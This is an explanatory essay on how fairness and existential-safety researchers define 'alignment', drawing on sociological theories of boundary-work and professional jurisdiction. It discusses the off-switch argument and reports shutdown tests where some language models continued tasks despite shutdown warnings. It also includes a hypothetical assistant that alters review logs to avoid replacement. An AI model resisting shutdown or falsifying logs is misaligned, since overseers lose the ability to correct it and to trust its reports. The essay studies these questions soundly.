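# How fairness researchers and existential safety researchers drew boundaries around the word "alignment"

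## The two research communities

Two groups of researchers study what can go wrong with artificial intelligence (AI). Fairness researchers study the discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour that AI systems already cause. Existential safety researchers ask whether AI far more capable than today's could escape human control and kill everyone, or leave humanity permanently powerless. Many writers call the first field "AI ethics" and the second "AI safety". Both groups use the word "alignment", loosely the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it, but they disagree about what the word covers.

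"Existential risk" covers more than extinction. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, which includes both the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and any permanent and drastic loss of that life's chances of a good future. A world where people survive, but under machines they can never remove, could therefore count. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that fairness researchers sometimes use "existential" to describe a threat to the survival of a particular person or community.

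### Fairness researchers

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is a clear example of fairness research. It audited three commercial face-analysis programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru was at Microsoft Research, part of one of the audited companies.

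They needed new photographs. In the two existing test collections they examined, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, and a program could do badly on everyone else and still score well. So Buolamwini and Gebru gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries because many of the members were women and because skin colour differs so much between the African and the Nordic ones. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the authors counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". The error rates came out like this:

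| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A buyer who looked only at the last column would have thought all three programs were fairly good. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in the portraits but at least 61% of the mistakes.

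To check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, where image quality was comparable to that of the European ones. The gap remained, and Microsoft's program misclassified only darker-skinned women in that group. The researchers did not settle on a cause. Darker skin may go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were scarce in the companies' training data.

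"Gender Shades" audited software that guesses gender, which is a different task from recognising a face, and it did not trace an injury to any particular person. It raised concerns about where such software is used, noting that at least 117 million Americans were in police face-recognition networks and that a confident wrong match could get someone accused of a crime.

Besides audits of this kind, fairness researchers study people who cannot appeal automated decisions, software that manages workers, data that companies collect without consent, and the environmental harm AI causes. The field's main conference, ACM FAccT, lists economic incentives and the distribution of power among its subjects. Its subjects also include whether people should hand certain decisions to computers at all, a question that greater accuracy cannot settle.

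The conference grew out of a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency that Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised in December 2014 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. NIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* cites growing anxiety about machine learning in employment, health care, education and policing as the reason for the workshop. A full conference followed at New York University's law school in February 2018. ACM FAccT (2018) expected more than 450 people, from computer science, statistics, the social sciences and law, and *Gender Shades* appeared in its first proceedings. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to critical theory, applied ethics and science and technology studies, the social study of how science and technology get made. People with that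 training tend to see a biased program as the product of an unequal society as well as of faulty code, and to ask whose interests the program's goal represents.

### Existential safety researchers

Existential safety researchers often use the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling its off switch improves its chances of success, even if nobody programmed it with a survival instinct. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. These researchers worry about a system capable enough to act on this reasoning against people who are trying to stop it.

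*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) credits the general argument to Omohundro's 2008 work and the coffee version to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the paper's co-authors. It then models the argument as a small game. A robot with a plan can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait, which gives a human the chance to switch it off. The plan is worth *U* to the human, which may be positive or negative, and switching off is worth zero. The robot aims to do well by the human but does not know *U*.

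Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance to *U* = 10 and a 40% chance to *U* = −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because a human who knows her own interests will stop the plan whenever it is bad. The robot therefore does best to leave the switch alone.

That result depends on the robot being unsure whether its plan is good. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and if it also expects the human to make mistakes, it does better to disable the switch. Occasionally a robot should not defer. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. The hard part is building a system that defers to people when it should and still does useful work.

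Thorstad thinks the coffee argument proves little about human extinction without further assumptions. A real system may have several goals, and some of them, such as regard for people's welfare, could count against resisting shutdown. The argument also has to hold in the particular situations where the system's actions would lead to catastrophe, which would wreck many goals, quite possibly including the system's own.

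Experiments have not settled the question. In shutdown tests on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, some leading models continued a task after being told that the next step would shut them down. Clearer instructions often reduced or eliminated the behaviour, and in the most thorough of these studies, by Thorstad's account, nothing harmful was at stake. The tests are evidence that the behaviour can occur, but weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do when a great deal is at stake.

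The two examples rest on different kinds of evidence. Buolamwini and Gebru counted errors in commercial products. The shutdown argument concerns systems that nobody has built yet, and existential safety researchers have to extrapolate from theory and weaker systems because they cannot wait for the event they fear to happen and then study it. Someone can find the audit convincing and the extrapolation unconvincing without being prejudiced against these researchers.

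The existential safety community began largely outside universities. By its own account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within three years Yudkowsky had concluded that such an AI would not automatically share human values, and the institute turned to that problem instead. His blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI led to the community blog LessWrong. The institute took its current name in 2013, and it now holds that extinction is the default outcome and that all AI development should stop until someone has solved the alignment problem.

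Bostrom gave these ideas a base at Oxford, where he directed the Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in 2024. In a 2003 paper he had popularised the thought experiment of a machine that pursues making paperclips at the expense of everything else. In 2016 Russell founded a centre at Berkeley to work on AI compatible with human interests. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, most academics dismissed the subject until quite recently; the AI professor David Krueger told the publication that they thought it "very fringe".

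Effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most good per unit of money or time, started with causes like malaria nets. Its members took up risks from AI early and brought recruits and donors to the field. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, grew out of the movement.) *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how several overlapping groups merged into one community through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. A student could read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in a campus group, argue about it online, and go on to a job at an AI company while still reading the same forums.

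Many existential safety researchers now work at AI companies or at non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Much of their daily work consists of looking for ways a system can score well on its training goal without doing what its designers intended, testing whether it behaves reliably in unfamiliar conditions, and trying to work out what happens inside it. Some publish first on LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where debate is quick and membership depends on the trust of existing members. Transformer argues that this speed and familiarity have reduced outside scrutiny.

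### Rough labels

The usual names for the two fields, "AI ethics" and "AI safety", do not distinguish them well. Bristow and colleagues observe that effective altruism is itself a position in moral philosophy, so "ethics" hardly separates fairness researchers from people who worry about extinction. "Safety" has the same problem, because a biased policing system threatens the safety of anyone it wrongly singles out. Häggström (2026), in *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, calls both terms "fuzzy around the edges".

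Researchers have drawn the boundary of AI safety in different places. *AI safety* (2020), a statistical survey of the literature, counted fairness, privacy and AI ethics as areas of AI safety alongside safe shutdown. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On that view, *Gender Shades* is safety research. They find the view appealing but at odds with how safety researchers and organisations tend to think and talk.

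Besides objecting to the names, Bristow and colleagues argue that the picture of two opposed camps is a stereotype. They consider it risky because people who learn to see a field as us against them become less willing to trust each other and collaborate. Many people fit neither camp, including security specialists, open-source developers, regulators, people outside rich countries, and accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. Both the political left and the political right include people on either side of the question of uncontrollable AI. Neither supposed camp trusts technology companies to police themselves, and both support many of the same policies.

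Publication records partly support this. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by whether they matched terms from a list of safety keywords, a list of ethics keywords, or both. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched both lists. But researchers can write about both sets of topics without either community regarding them as members.

The objection is strongest as a warning about individuals, because nobody can infer a researcher's views from the conferences they attend. The two communities still differ, as Bristow and colleagues acknowledge. They identify a root disagreement about how likely AI agents are to escape all control, which affects, among other things, what each community considers urgent and which laws it considers proportionate. They also see a difference in values. Existential safety work leans towards protecting the greatest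 number of people, including future generations, while fairness work gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields and found perhaps the most striking overlap in methods for learning human values and preferences. A familiar example is training on human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model to give more of the kind that people preferred. An existential safety researcher may ask whether the model has learned to do what people want or only to look as if it does. A fairness researcher may ask who did the rating and whose preferences the developers never collected. Both groups say they want AI to serve human values, yet 75% of the fairness researchers' papers and 60% of the existential safety researchers'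 papers never refer to the other field, and members of the two groups seldom write papers together.

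## Boundary-work and professional jurisdiction

Researchers who work on related problems may ignore each other because they trained in different departments or sincerely disagree about what matters. But a group can also gain money, jobs and government attention by becoming the one people associate with a word like "alignment", which gives it a reason to keep others out. Sociologists developed two theories of such contests long before this one. Boundary-work concerns how scientists describe science in public, and jurisdiction concerns how occupations win and lose control over particular kinds of work.

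### Boundary-work

Philosophers have long looked for a feature that every science has and nothing else has. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, meaning that a theory is not scientific if no observation could refute it. By the early 1980s many scholars had given up the search, because each proposed feature was shared by some non-sciences or missing from some sciences. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, pointed out that people still draw the line in practice. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. Grants, posts and public trust depend on where the line falls, so Gieryn treated it as a practical problem for scientists and asked what they gain by drawing it where they do.

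In boundary-work, scientists publicly define science by selected features of their methods, values or organisation in order to exclude a rival. Gieryn expected scientists to do this when they want to expand into territory that another occupation claims, expel rivals who also call themselves scientists, or stop outsiders from controlling their work.

His example of expansion is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, when a scientific career paid badly. Tyndall faced competition from the churches, which had power over education and claimed credit when prayers seemed to end an illness. He also faced competition from engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs made it seem that a country could get rich without scientists. Tyndall distinguished science from religion by describing it as useful and based on observed fact. He encouraged a proposal to have the nation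 pray for the patients of one hospital and compare death rates before and after, but nobody ran the experiment. When he compared science with engineering, he described it as theoretical, a search for the unseen causes behind facts, and said it no more needed practical uses than Homer's *Iliad* did.

Tyndall described science differently in these lectures because his rival had changed, not because science had. Gieryn does not accuse him of lying, because science is both practical and theoretical. Tyndall could honestly describe it either way, and his interests guided which description he chose.

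Gieryn's example of expulsion comes from Edinburgh in the early 1800s, where phrenologists claimed to read people's characters from the bumps on their skulls. Their leading advocate there, George Combe, held that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women. The philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one, and invited the public to observe nature and judge. His critics answered that only trained people could judge. The critics won, and Combe was refused both a university chair in logic and a phrenology section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Physiological psychologists nonetheless adopted some phrenological ideas without admitting Combe to their field.

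The case about control is a 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences. Reagan administration officials thought the Soviet Union was using openly published American research to build weapons, and they wanted restrictions. The Academy's panel replied that universities do basic research, which contributes very little to the leak of military technology, and it blamed equipment sales and espionage. Elsewhere in the report, it reminded legislators that American technology depends on basic research and hinted that Washington was underfunding it. The panel sharply distinguished basic from applied science when it argued against controls, but emphasized their connection when it argued for funding. Gieryn notes that these arguments need not contradict each other, since basic knowledge can become useful with time.

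In these cases, the boundary separated science from something outside it, or from something that opponents had pushed out of it. Gieryn expected the same style of argument between disciplines and specialties within science, and the dispute between fairness and existential safety researchers is mostly of this kind.

If the theory fits, descriptions of alignment should change depending on which rival field a researcher is contrasting it with. An existential safety researcher might call alignment a technical problem when contrasting it with ethics, and a question about humanity's values when contrasting it with ordinary product engineering. A fairness researcher might stress measured harm when arguing against speculation about future machines, and moral judgement when arguing against engineers who hope to remove bias with a software patch. Each side would also have dismissive labels for people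 who use the word differently, and researchers threatened with regulation would tend to blame harm on whoever used their work.

Boundary-work theory would be weaker if researchers defined "alignment" the same way in a grant application, a newspaper and a technical paper, especially if a broader or narrower definition would have brought them money or allies. It would also be weaker if they regularly held their own side to the standard they used to exclude the other.

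### Jurisdiction

In *The System of Professions* (1988), Abbott started from the work experts do rather than what they say about themselves. He called the link between a profession and its work "jurisdiction". *Muscling in and Making Space* (2025), a study of surgical care for older people, quotes his account of how expert knowledge lets an occupation classify a problem, reason about it and act on it. Abbott called these steps diagnosis, inference and treatment. For example, a doctor decides that a patient's chest pain comes from the heart, works out what is likely to help that patient, and prescribes it.

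Suppose a hiring program ranks women below equally qualified men. A fairness researcher may diagnose discrimination, reason about who benefits from it, and recommend auditing the program, giving applicants a right of appeal, or scrapping the program. An existential safety researcher may say that the program learned to imitate past hiring decisions when its designers wanted it to find good workers, and recommend training and supervising it differently. Both diagnoses can be right, but a company that accepts one has a reason to hire the people who offered it.

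Abstract knowledge lets a profession take over new problems. Carrigan, in *Generative AI and the threat to the academic profession*, quotes Abbott's remark that medicine had recently seized alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children. Railway dispatchers, by contrast, scheduled traffic skilfully, but their knowledge stayed tied to railways, and a different group came to control the general study of scheduling and logistics, now called operations research.

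"Alignment" is abstract enough that existential safety researchers can use it to claim problems that fairness researchers study. If it means that a system pursues the goal its designers intended, then a biased hiring program is one example of a general alignment failure. Fairness researchers can make a similar claim using the concept of unaccountable power, by describing a machine that escapes human control as an extreme case of something they already study in companies and police forces.

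A profession's claim to its work can weaken if the work becomes too routine. Carrigan writes in *Generative AI, the threat of automation and the treatment/diagnosis link* that Abbott warned that if a diagnosis always leads to the same treatment, people will ask why a cheaper worker cannot deliver it. A bias audit that becomes a checklist, or a shutdown test that anyone can run with one command, may spread widely while its inventors lose control of it.

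Professions press their claims in the workplace, before the public and in law. *Working Under the Gun* (2021) observes that law, public opinion and the way hospitals divide up work all support medicine's exclusive right to perform surgery. But a profession's claims are not always equally accepted in all three settings. *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), an earlier article by Abbott, lists the national treaties that American lawyers made with their competitors, including collection agencies in 1937 and accountants in 1944. Abbott gave these treaties little attention because they had little to do with what happened at work. Likewise, a law or a company's published policy on alignment might reveal little about who decides whether a model is ready for release.

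Few disputes between professions end with one in full control. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) lists five limited settlements that Abbott distinguished. The table adds full jurisdiction, and its last column gives a hypothetical version of each settlement for alignment.

| Settlement | How it works | What it might look like for alignment |
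|---|---|---|
| Full jurisdiction | One profession controls the task | One community defines alignment and does the work that goes by that name |
| Subordination | One profession directs the work and others have a place under it | Fairness researchers test for bias in a programme that existential safety researchers run, or the other way round |
| Intellectual jurisdiction | One profession controls the knowledge but lets others practise | One community writes the theory and the tests, and any engineer may apply them |
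| Division of labour | Professions of equal standing take parts that depend on each other | One handles discrimination, the other handles loss of control, and a release needs both |
| Advisory jurisdiction | One profession may interpret or partly modify what another does | One community comments on systems that the other community controls |
| Client differentiation | Different practitioners serve different clients | One works mainly for AI companies, the other for regulators or for people whom AI has harmed |

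Nursing is the standard example of subordination. Schönfelder and Nilsen (2016), in *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix*, report that Abbott described this subordination as the result of a lost power struggle with medicine. They also show that head counts are a poor guide to who has authority. Sweden and Germany had almost the same number of nurses per doctor, 2.9 and 3.0, but Swedish nurses had a high degree of autonomy while German nurses worked under doctors' authority. Similarly, counting alignment papers or researchers will not show who is in charge.

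The nurses' settlement later shifted. By 2011, seven of the countries that Kroezen and colleagues studied had given nurses some right to prescribe medicines. In one common arrangement, a doctor makes the initial diagnosis and a nurse then prescribes in consultation with the doctor. They classify this as a division of labour. Where nurses can diagnose and prescribe independently, which is rare, both professions hold full jurisdiction. Nurses seemed to get wider rights where the main pressure for change was efficiency. A health service's desire for efficiency may have mattered as much as which profession argued better, and a government or an AI company could similarly influence the boundaries around "alignment".

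Outside events can also affect contests between professions. Accountants spent years trying to form joint firms with lawyers. In July 2000 the American Bar Association's governing body rejected its own commission's proposal to allow such firms in the United States, but state bars kept debating the idea. Then Enron and other companies collapsed in accounting scandals, accountants lost credibility, and the state bars' debates tapered off. Nnona (2006), in *Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History*, warns against explaining such a contest by envy, scheming or lobbying alone. These explanations may be partly true, but they leave out the history and circumstances that made one profession vulnerable.

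Applied to alignment, Abbott's theory predicts that each community will try to redescribe the other's problems as special cases of its own, that both will take their claims to companies, the public and lawmakers, and that some settlement will follow. The last prediction is weak because Abbott's six types of settlement cover so many outcomes that finding one proves little. Schönfelder and Nilsen complain that the concept of jurisdiction lacks testable parameters. *The system of professions*, a 2019 review of Abbott's book of the same title, concludes that the theory can help predict where professions will fight, but not who will win.

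Abbott's theory would have better support if one community had gained or lost control over work that the other had claimed. It would have little to explain if both communities simply grew, using money and jobs that the other had never sought. If "alignment" changed its meaning while the same people kept doing the same work, the dispute would be about a label, and Gieryn's theory could fit even though Abbott's did not.

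### Cultures of evidence and shared objects

Two further ideas from the sociology of science help explain parts of the dispute that competition does not. In *Epistemic Cultures*, Knorr Cetina (1999) compared high-energy physics with molecular biology, two empirical sciences that understand and carry out empirical research differently. She used the term "epistemic culture" for the arrangements that determine how a field knows what it knows.

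Fairness researchers audit products in use, while existential safety researchers reason about machines that nobody has built. This may be a difference in epistemic culture, which can exist even if neither community gains anything from it. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* uses the term in its title.

A boundary object lets people work together without agreeing. Star and Griesemer (1989) developed the idea in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, from a study of the early decades of a zoology museum at Berkeley. The museum depended on its director, a wealthy patron, university administrators, and amateur collectors and trappers, who had different concerns. A dead bird in a drawer meant different things to an amateur birdwatcher and a professional biologist, but both could use it because it was still recognisably the same bird.

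"Alignment" could work as a boundary object, something that different groups share but use in their own ways. A company, a philosopher and an auditor can all say they want aligned AI and sit on the same panel while pursuing different projects. On this view, the word's vagueness is useful, and problems should arise when somebody has to settle on one meaning, for instance to decide which grant applications qualify. Writers on AI safety law have since borrowed the idea. It also offers an alternative to Gieryn's theory of boundary-work, because a word whose meaning changes from one setting to another may be helping people cooperate.

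### Experts without a licence

Neither community is a profession in the everyday sense. Nobody needs a licence to do alignment research, and nobody can lose the right to do it. The lawyers Abbott studied, by contrast, could complain to their associations about unqualified people doing legal work, and he used those complaints as data.

But Carrigan quotes Abbott as calling professions "exclusive occupational groups applying somewhat abstract knowledge to particular cases", a definition that does not depend on licences. Beauticians can be licensed, but a licence does not give them the abstract knowledge that a profession uses to redefine its problems and take on new ones. Scholars have also used the theory for research fields. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* (2018) applies it to the people who measure research by counting publications and citations.

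The two fields fit the word "exclusive" less well. Many people publish in both, and a programmer can move from one to the other by changing jobs. Neither field requires a licence, so whether someone counts as an expert depends heavily on who treats them as one. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (2026) describes a view of expertise as something people build through their dealings with each other, rather than a fixed stock of knowledge they own. For alignment researchers, those dealings would include job offers, invitations from ministers, conference reviews and calls from journalists. Abbott's theory therefore fits best where someone has to choose between researchers, as when a government decides whom to put on an expert panel. It fits less well in open publishing, where one paper seldom keeps another from being published.

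Because neither community has a licence, both are also open to competition from outsiders. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, Abbott found that American lawyers competed mainly with corporations and British lawyers mainly with the state. AI companies and governments could likewise take control of alignment while the two research communities argue. Discussing librarians and other information professionals, the 2019 review of Abbott's book warns that a field that cannot agree on its name or basic vocabulary may be easier for outsiders to take over.

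### Telling boundary-work from disagreement

The phrenologists lost their place in science, but phrenology was also wrong. Hamilton could have disliked Combe, worried about the standing of Edinburgh's experts and still measured correctly. Nearly everyone benefits when people accept their views, and people often sincerely hold the views that benefit them. Showing that a researcher benefits from a definition is therefore not enough to show that the definition is wrong or the researcher insincere.

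One might distinguish boundary-work from substantive disagreement by first identifying the belief about facts or values that would justify a given statement about what "alignment" covers. The next step is to compare statements by the same person or organisation to different audiences, against different rivals and at different times. It is boundary-work if the definition changes with the audience or the reward while the belief stays the same. It is substantive disagreement if the definition stays the same even when changing it would be advantageous, or changes because new evidence or a better argument has changed the belief. A dispute can contain both, and a single statement is usually not enough to tell them apart.

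Tyndall's lectures are boundary-work by this rule because his picture of science changed with his opponent. So is the Academy's report, which distinguished basic from applied research only when that suited its purpose. Hamilton's objection is not boundary-work by this rule. He told Combe that a fixed standard and an agreed scale were missing, and the objection would have been equally sound from someone with no reputation to protect. Combe's exclusion is partly boundary-work. The failure of a group's ideas cannot fully explain why a field adopts some of them but keeps the group's members out, though it may explain much of Combe's exclusion, because he also defended claims that had failed.

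A researcher who explains alignment to a newspaper in simpler words has not changed the word's boundary. The boundary changes only if the word covers different problems or people. Two members of a community who define the word differently are not being inconsistent either, because each may have kept the same definition for years. Disagreements about values count as substantive just as much as disagreements about facts. Someone who gives great weight to future generations, for example, may put extinction at the centre of alignment whoever is listening.

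Changes of mind are the hardest to judge. A researcher may adopt a broader definition of "alignment" in the same month that a funder starts paying for broader work. The change is more likely to reflect conviction if the researcher gives a new argument for the definition and keeps it after the funding ends, and less likely if they return to the old one with their next funder. In many cases the record ends too early to tell.

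Opportunists are also easier to spot with this rule than people whose interests never change. A company that has always defined alignment to suit its products will look consistent. Its statements are more revealing when that definition works against its interests, for example when one of its own products fails to meet it.

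## What alignment has meant since 2014

Researchers have defined "alignment" in many ways since 2014, and an AI system can be aligned under one definition and misaligned under another. The definitions differ mainly in whose wishes or interests count, and in whether a system must succeed in serving them or only try to.

The first is a screener. An employer sets it to pick the applicants who most resemble the company's best-rated staff of the past ten years, nearly all of whom came from one group. The screener does this, reports its true scores, and can be switched off by anyone in the office. It picks 150 of 500 applicants from the favoured group (30%) and 90 of 500 from another group (18%), so the second group's selection rate is 0.6 of the first's. US agencies have long used a ratio of four-fifths, or 0.8, as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. To reach it, the screener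 would have had to pick 120 people from the second group. Some of the people it turned away could have done the job as well as those it picked.

The second system is an assistant at another company with a similar history. It picks 120 people well from each group of 500. But it has worked out that a review might lead the staff to replace it, so it alters the logs they use to check its work.

### From "Friendly AI" to alignment

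Before existential safety researchers used the term "alignment", they spoke of "Friendly AI". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined this as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. The definition concerns behavior, so a Friendly AI does not need anything like a human instinct for friendship. Yudkowsky ruled out solutions that work only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, because he expected them to fail in the long run.

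To show what friendly behaviour might be, Yudkowsky imagined a planet where one party, the Dexters, wants everyone to drive on the right and another, the Sinisters, wants everyone to drive on the left. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not think of an interesting real issue that people argue about in such purely practical terms. Hiring is not such an issue, because the employer and the two groups of applicants could agree on every fact about the screener's shortlist and still disagree about whether it is fair.

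By 2014 MIRI and Stuart Russell both disliked Bostrom's term "the control problem" and wanted another. That November Russell wrote about "the value alignment problem". He was concerned with a machine's utility function, the score it tries to maximise. If the score leaves out something people care about, the machine will often push the missing thing to an extreme. The screener has the same fault on a small scale, since its score leaves out fairness between groups.

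In an essay for the online magazine Edge, Russell suggested that machines could learn human values by watching people. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee in the morning learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. It learns to help people get what they value rather than to want coffee itself. Before any serious action, it should ask them at length what they want.

Russell thought that domestic robots and self-driving cars would need a good deal of the human value system, and that this was a much more immediate reason for the research than the danger to the species. His idea of value alignment therefore always covered more than superintelligence. He also noticed early on that people's values differ. In lecture slides, he listed variation across individuals and cultures among the "obvious difficulties" and predicted that moral philosophy would become a major industry.

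MIRI applied the word to a much smaller class of machines, and the screener is far too simple to be one of them. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), posted on 23 December, introduced an agenda for research on superintelligent systems. That agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), used "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", to describe "a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals".

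Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know how to build a system that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify beneficial goals, and how to make sure the system helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Four of their six research topics concerned the first question, because they thought it offered the most problems researchers could already work on. They described a search program meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The program turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A smarter system might find shortcuts nobody had imagined, so they wanted a theory of why a design would work, in addition to tests showing that it did.

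The assistant with the altered logs is close to what existential safety researchers feared, because a superintelligent system would have a motive to deceive its operators for the same reason that the coffee robot would resist being switched off.

It is unclear who first called the problem "alignment". Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalled that Russell suggested the word to the institute in 2014, before anyone used it in public. But when asked at an event, Russell reportedly said that he had not coined the name. Both accounts could be true if Russell passed on a phrase he had met elsewhere. Shapiro and Shachter had already written about "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper. In its drafts, MIRI still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November.

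Bensinger also explained that MIRI dropped the word "value" because it did not want people to think that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem. Russell wanted machines with good goals that defer to people, while MIRI wanted good results by any technical means that worked, including confining a machine or limiting its abilities. "Alignment" therefore had at least two meanings from the start, both from people who worried about superintelligent machines.

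### From humanity to the operator

Within two years MIRI had also changed its answer on whose interests counted. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) asked how to ensure that the behaviour of learning systems is "aligned with the interests of the operators". They also wanted these systems to pose no risk to society at large, and their opening example is about harm to bystanders. A system looking for a cure for Parkinson's disease might plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, or it might plan to multiply robotic laboratories, which would give the operators the same cure but do great damage to the biosphere.

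A member of MIRI's staff later gave a reason for the change. The institute had long hoped for a machine that would work out what everyone would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and then combine those wishes fairly. As machine learning progressed, MIRI came to believe there would not be time to settle the details. In practice "aligned" came to mean something more like "aimable". A favourite test problem was to get an AI to produce two strawberries identical down to the cell, without anything strange happening along the way. The problem appealed partly because it involved so little moral philosophy. Soares glanced over this history and thought it did not quite match his memory.

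If the history is roughly right, MIRI changed its definition because it had changed its mind about what was feasible. That is a substantive reason, and it doesn't suggest that MIRI was trying to exclude anyone. But the new definition also set aside the question of whose values a machine should serve, which fairness researchers would have asked first.

Some of the technical work would have helped fairness researchers anyway. Taylor and colleagues retold a parable about an army program that learned to distinguish Soviet from American tanks. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American tanks on a cloudy one, so the program had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. They wanted systems that detect when their training examples don't settle a question and ask a person about it. Such a system for screening job applicants might detect that nearly all its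 examples of good employees came from one group, and ask the employer whether group membership should count.

In April 2018 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed a narrower definition, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this "intent alignment", and the name is still used.

Christiano's definition is about motives, so it leaves out knowledge and skill. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them is still aligned, even if the operator prefers oranges. An aligned AI could also overlook a harmful side effect, or try to build another aligned AI and fail. Christiano acknowledged that the definition was imprecise, because it is hard to say what a machine is trying to do and even harder to say what a person wants.

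The screener counts as intent-aligned, if such a simple program can be said to try to do anything. It would still count if the employer had asked for a fair shortlist and the screener had tried but failed to produce one. The assistant does not count, because its employer wants to be able to check its work and the assistant is trying to prevent that.

Calling the screener intent-aligned does not excuse it. Christiano deliberately separated the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of finding out which thing is right. The two are still easy to confuse. In the AXRP interview, he defined alignment as an AI trying to do what "you" want. Within a few sentences he had switched from the person giving the orders to humanity as a whole, illustrating misalignment with a machine that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

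Some existential safety researchers objected to the narrower definition. Wei Dai argued that it left out problems he considered crucial, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs. He warned that if Christiano then called alignment the most urgent problem, people who used MIRI's broader definition would misunderstand him, and the problems he had left out would seem less important. Christiano had written that he preferred the narrow definition partly because the other problems were much less urgent, but he took this back in his reply. He said it was bad to use a definition to decide implicitly which research comes first, and he granted that choosing a meaning for a term with so much inertia was "a bit loaded".

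This exchange shows that a definition can affect where attention and money go, and that some of the people involved knew this. But it is weak evidence of boundary-work in Gieryn's sense. Christiano gave his reasons, kept the distinction when a critic pressed him on it, and withdrew the part he could not defend. Both men also belonged to the same community, so neither was excluding a rival field.

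### Alignment as a product feature

Most AI researchers could ignore these arguments until language models made the problem practical. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is a different skill from following instructions. When someone asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it responded with three more requests for stories. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, David Krueger, the AI professor whom Transformer interviewed, writes that GPT-3 could already do many tasks if users found a clever way to prompt it, and that alignment techniques let people use it without clever prompts. He says that problems researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to AI almost overnight.

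Companies now needed a definition they could train models to meet. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gave Anthropic one by defining an aligned AI as helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for missing details. An honest one gives accurate information and does not overstate its confidence or abilities. A harmless one refuses to help with dangerous acts and is not offensive or discriminatory, "either directly or through subtext or bias".

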